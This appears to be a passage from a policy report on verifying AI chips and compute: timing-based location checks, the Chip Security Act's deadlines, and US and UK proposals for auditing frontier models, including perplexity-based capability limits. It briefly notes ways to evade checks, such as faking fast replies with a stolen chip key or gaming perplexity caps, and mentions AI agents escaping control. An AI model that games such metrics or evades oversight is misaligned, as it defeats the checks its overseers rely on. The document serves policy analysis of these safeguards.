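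A busy network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling. To fake a fast reply, a smuggler would have to get the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and precise enough for export controls. GPS signals also have trouble getting through a data centre's walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The article cites an estimate that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 servers costing about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

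Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote *Tracking AI Chips* with two colleagues. The 2026 report, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five kinds of location check: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes signal timing. A good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only visits and signal timing met all four conditions.

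They then compared the costs of these two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. CSET still recommends visits as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of timing-based location checks at about 20 miles at best, a difference of only 0.2 milliseconds in the reply. The method therefore cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and it also cannot show who is using a chip remotely. Nvidia's own location software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, perhaps 1 per cent of the world's AI compute.

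None of these methods shows what a chip is computing. A chip that never leaves Kuala Lumpur can pass every location check while helping train a model that a safety treaty would forbid.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including signal timing and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Companies would have to tell the department whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when someone appeared to have tampered with it.

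The deadlines had grown since lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a basic security mechanism | 180 days after the law passes | One year |
| Companies must report possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

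Under the March version, stronger mechanisms might not be in place until four years after the law passed. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. This criticism is fair. Nuclear inspectors deal with the same problem by making some visits at random or at very short notice.

Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible, while Nvidia reportedly told Congressman Bill Foster in private that it could meet them. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A smuggled chip would therefore keep running after it failed a location check.

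The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December 2026, and Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) names the Act as one of three export-control bills in the package. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defence bill includes new chip-tracking requirements for businesses. According to a former White House official cited in the article, it would also direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. Five days before the text came out, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee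 endorsed adding the three export-control bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote.

The March version would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This may be the bill's most useful provision for preventing loss of control. Treaty inspectors would need such a register, and Rehman argues that the law should require it. The register would still leave out chips that stay in the United States, where the largest American developers have most of theirs.

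Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The licence would be verified before a chip could connect. This is close to the operating licence that CNAS proposed in 2024. Depending on how the bill defined the licence, the government could attach safety conditions to it as well as export rules.

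### Steps towards safety rules

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responds that the letter gave no detailed justification for its claims and could describe many different policies. IFP proposes a conditional version, in which the government would identify in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and give companies that conduct such research an incentive to move staff and compute to safety work or to serving customers.

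IFP also proposes that government and industry jointly build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre, which would be a big advance on current pilots that mostly use a single rack. The AI Futures Project thinks that before any of this is ready, the government could, as a stopgap, order companies to stop improving their frontier models and use all their compute to serve customers. This would rely more on auditors and company records than on special chips, as would the compute allocation disclosures that members of the group later proposed.

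By early December governments and companies had made several more formal commitments and proposals.

| Step | What someone would check | Who would check it | Link to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Companies' internal safety controls | Auditors the companies hire | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models before release | A new federal regulator | Could block a dangerous release, but not necessarily internal use |
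| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models, and possibly the speed of progress | Government evaluators inside companies | Direct |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | Human oversight, risks and incidents | Independent checkers | Direct, but still only principles |
| OpenAI's capability limits (proposal) | How well a model predicts text | Not settled | Direct, if the measure tracks dangerous abilities |

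Only the accord has a deadline in 2026. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies will have to choose auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. The standards would address the failure behind OpenAI's July incident if they required companies to list every job running without a monitor, but not if they only required a written safety policy.

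The bills would give the government more power, but they are much further from taking effect. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, explains that the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

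Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, so the limits might start after the period when they are most needed.

The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. Signatories would support human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. If they later wanted to verify one another's compliance, they would still have to negotiate what inspectors could see.

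OpenAI's proposal comes closest to a rule that a machine could check. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they would measure this by perplexity, a standard test of how well a model predicts text:

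perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A better model might give each of them one in six, for a perplexity of 6. A limit would therefore set the lowest perplexity a model could reach without further safeguards.

A program can calculate this number without judging the model's meaning or intent. A developer could prove its score with a zero-knowledge proof like those already available for smaller models.

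Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory could then stay within the limit while building more capable agents, which are the systems most likely to escape control.
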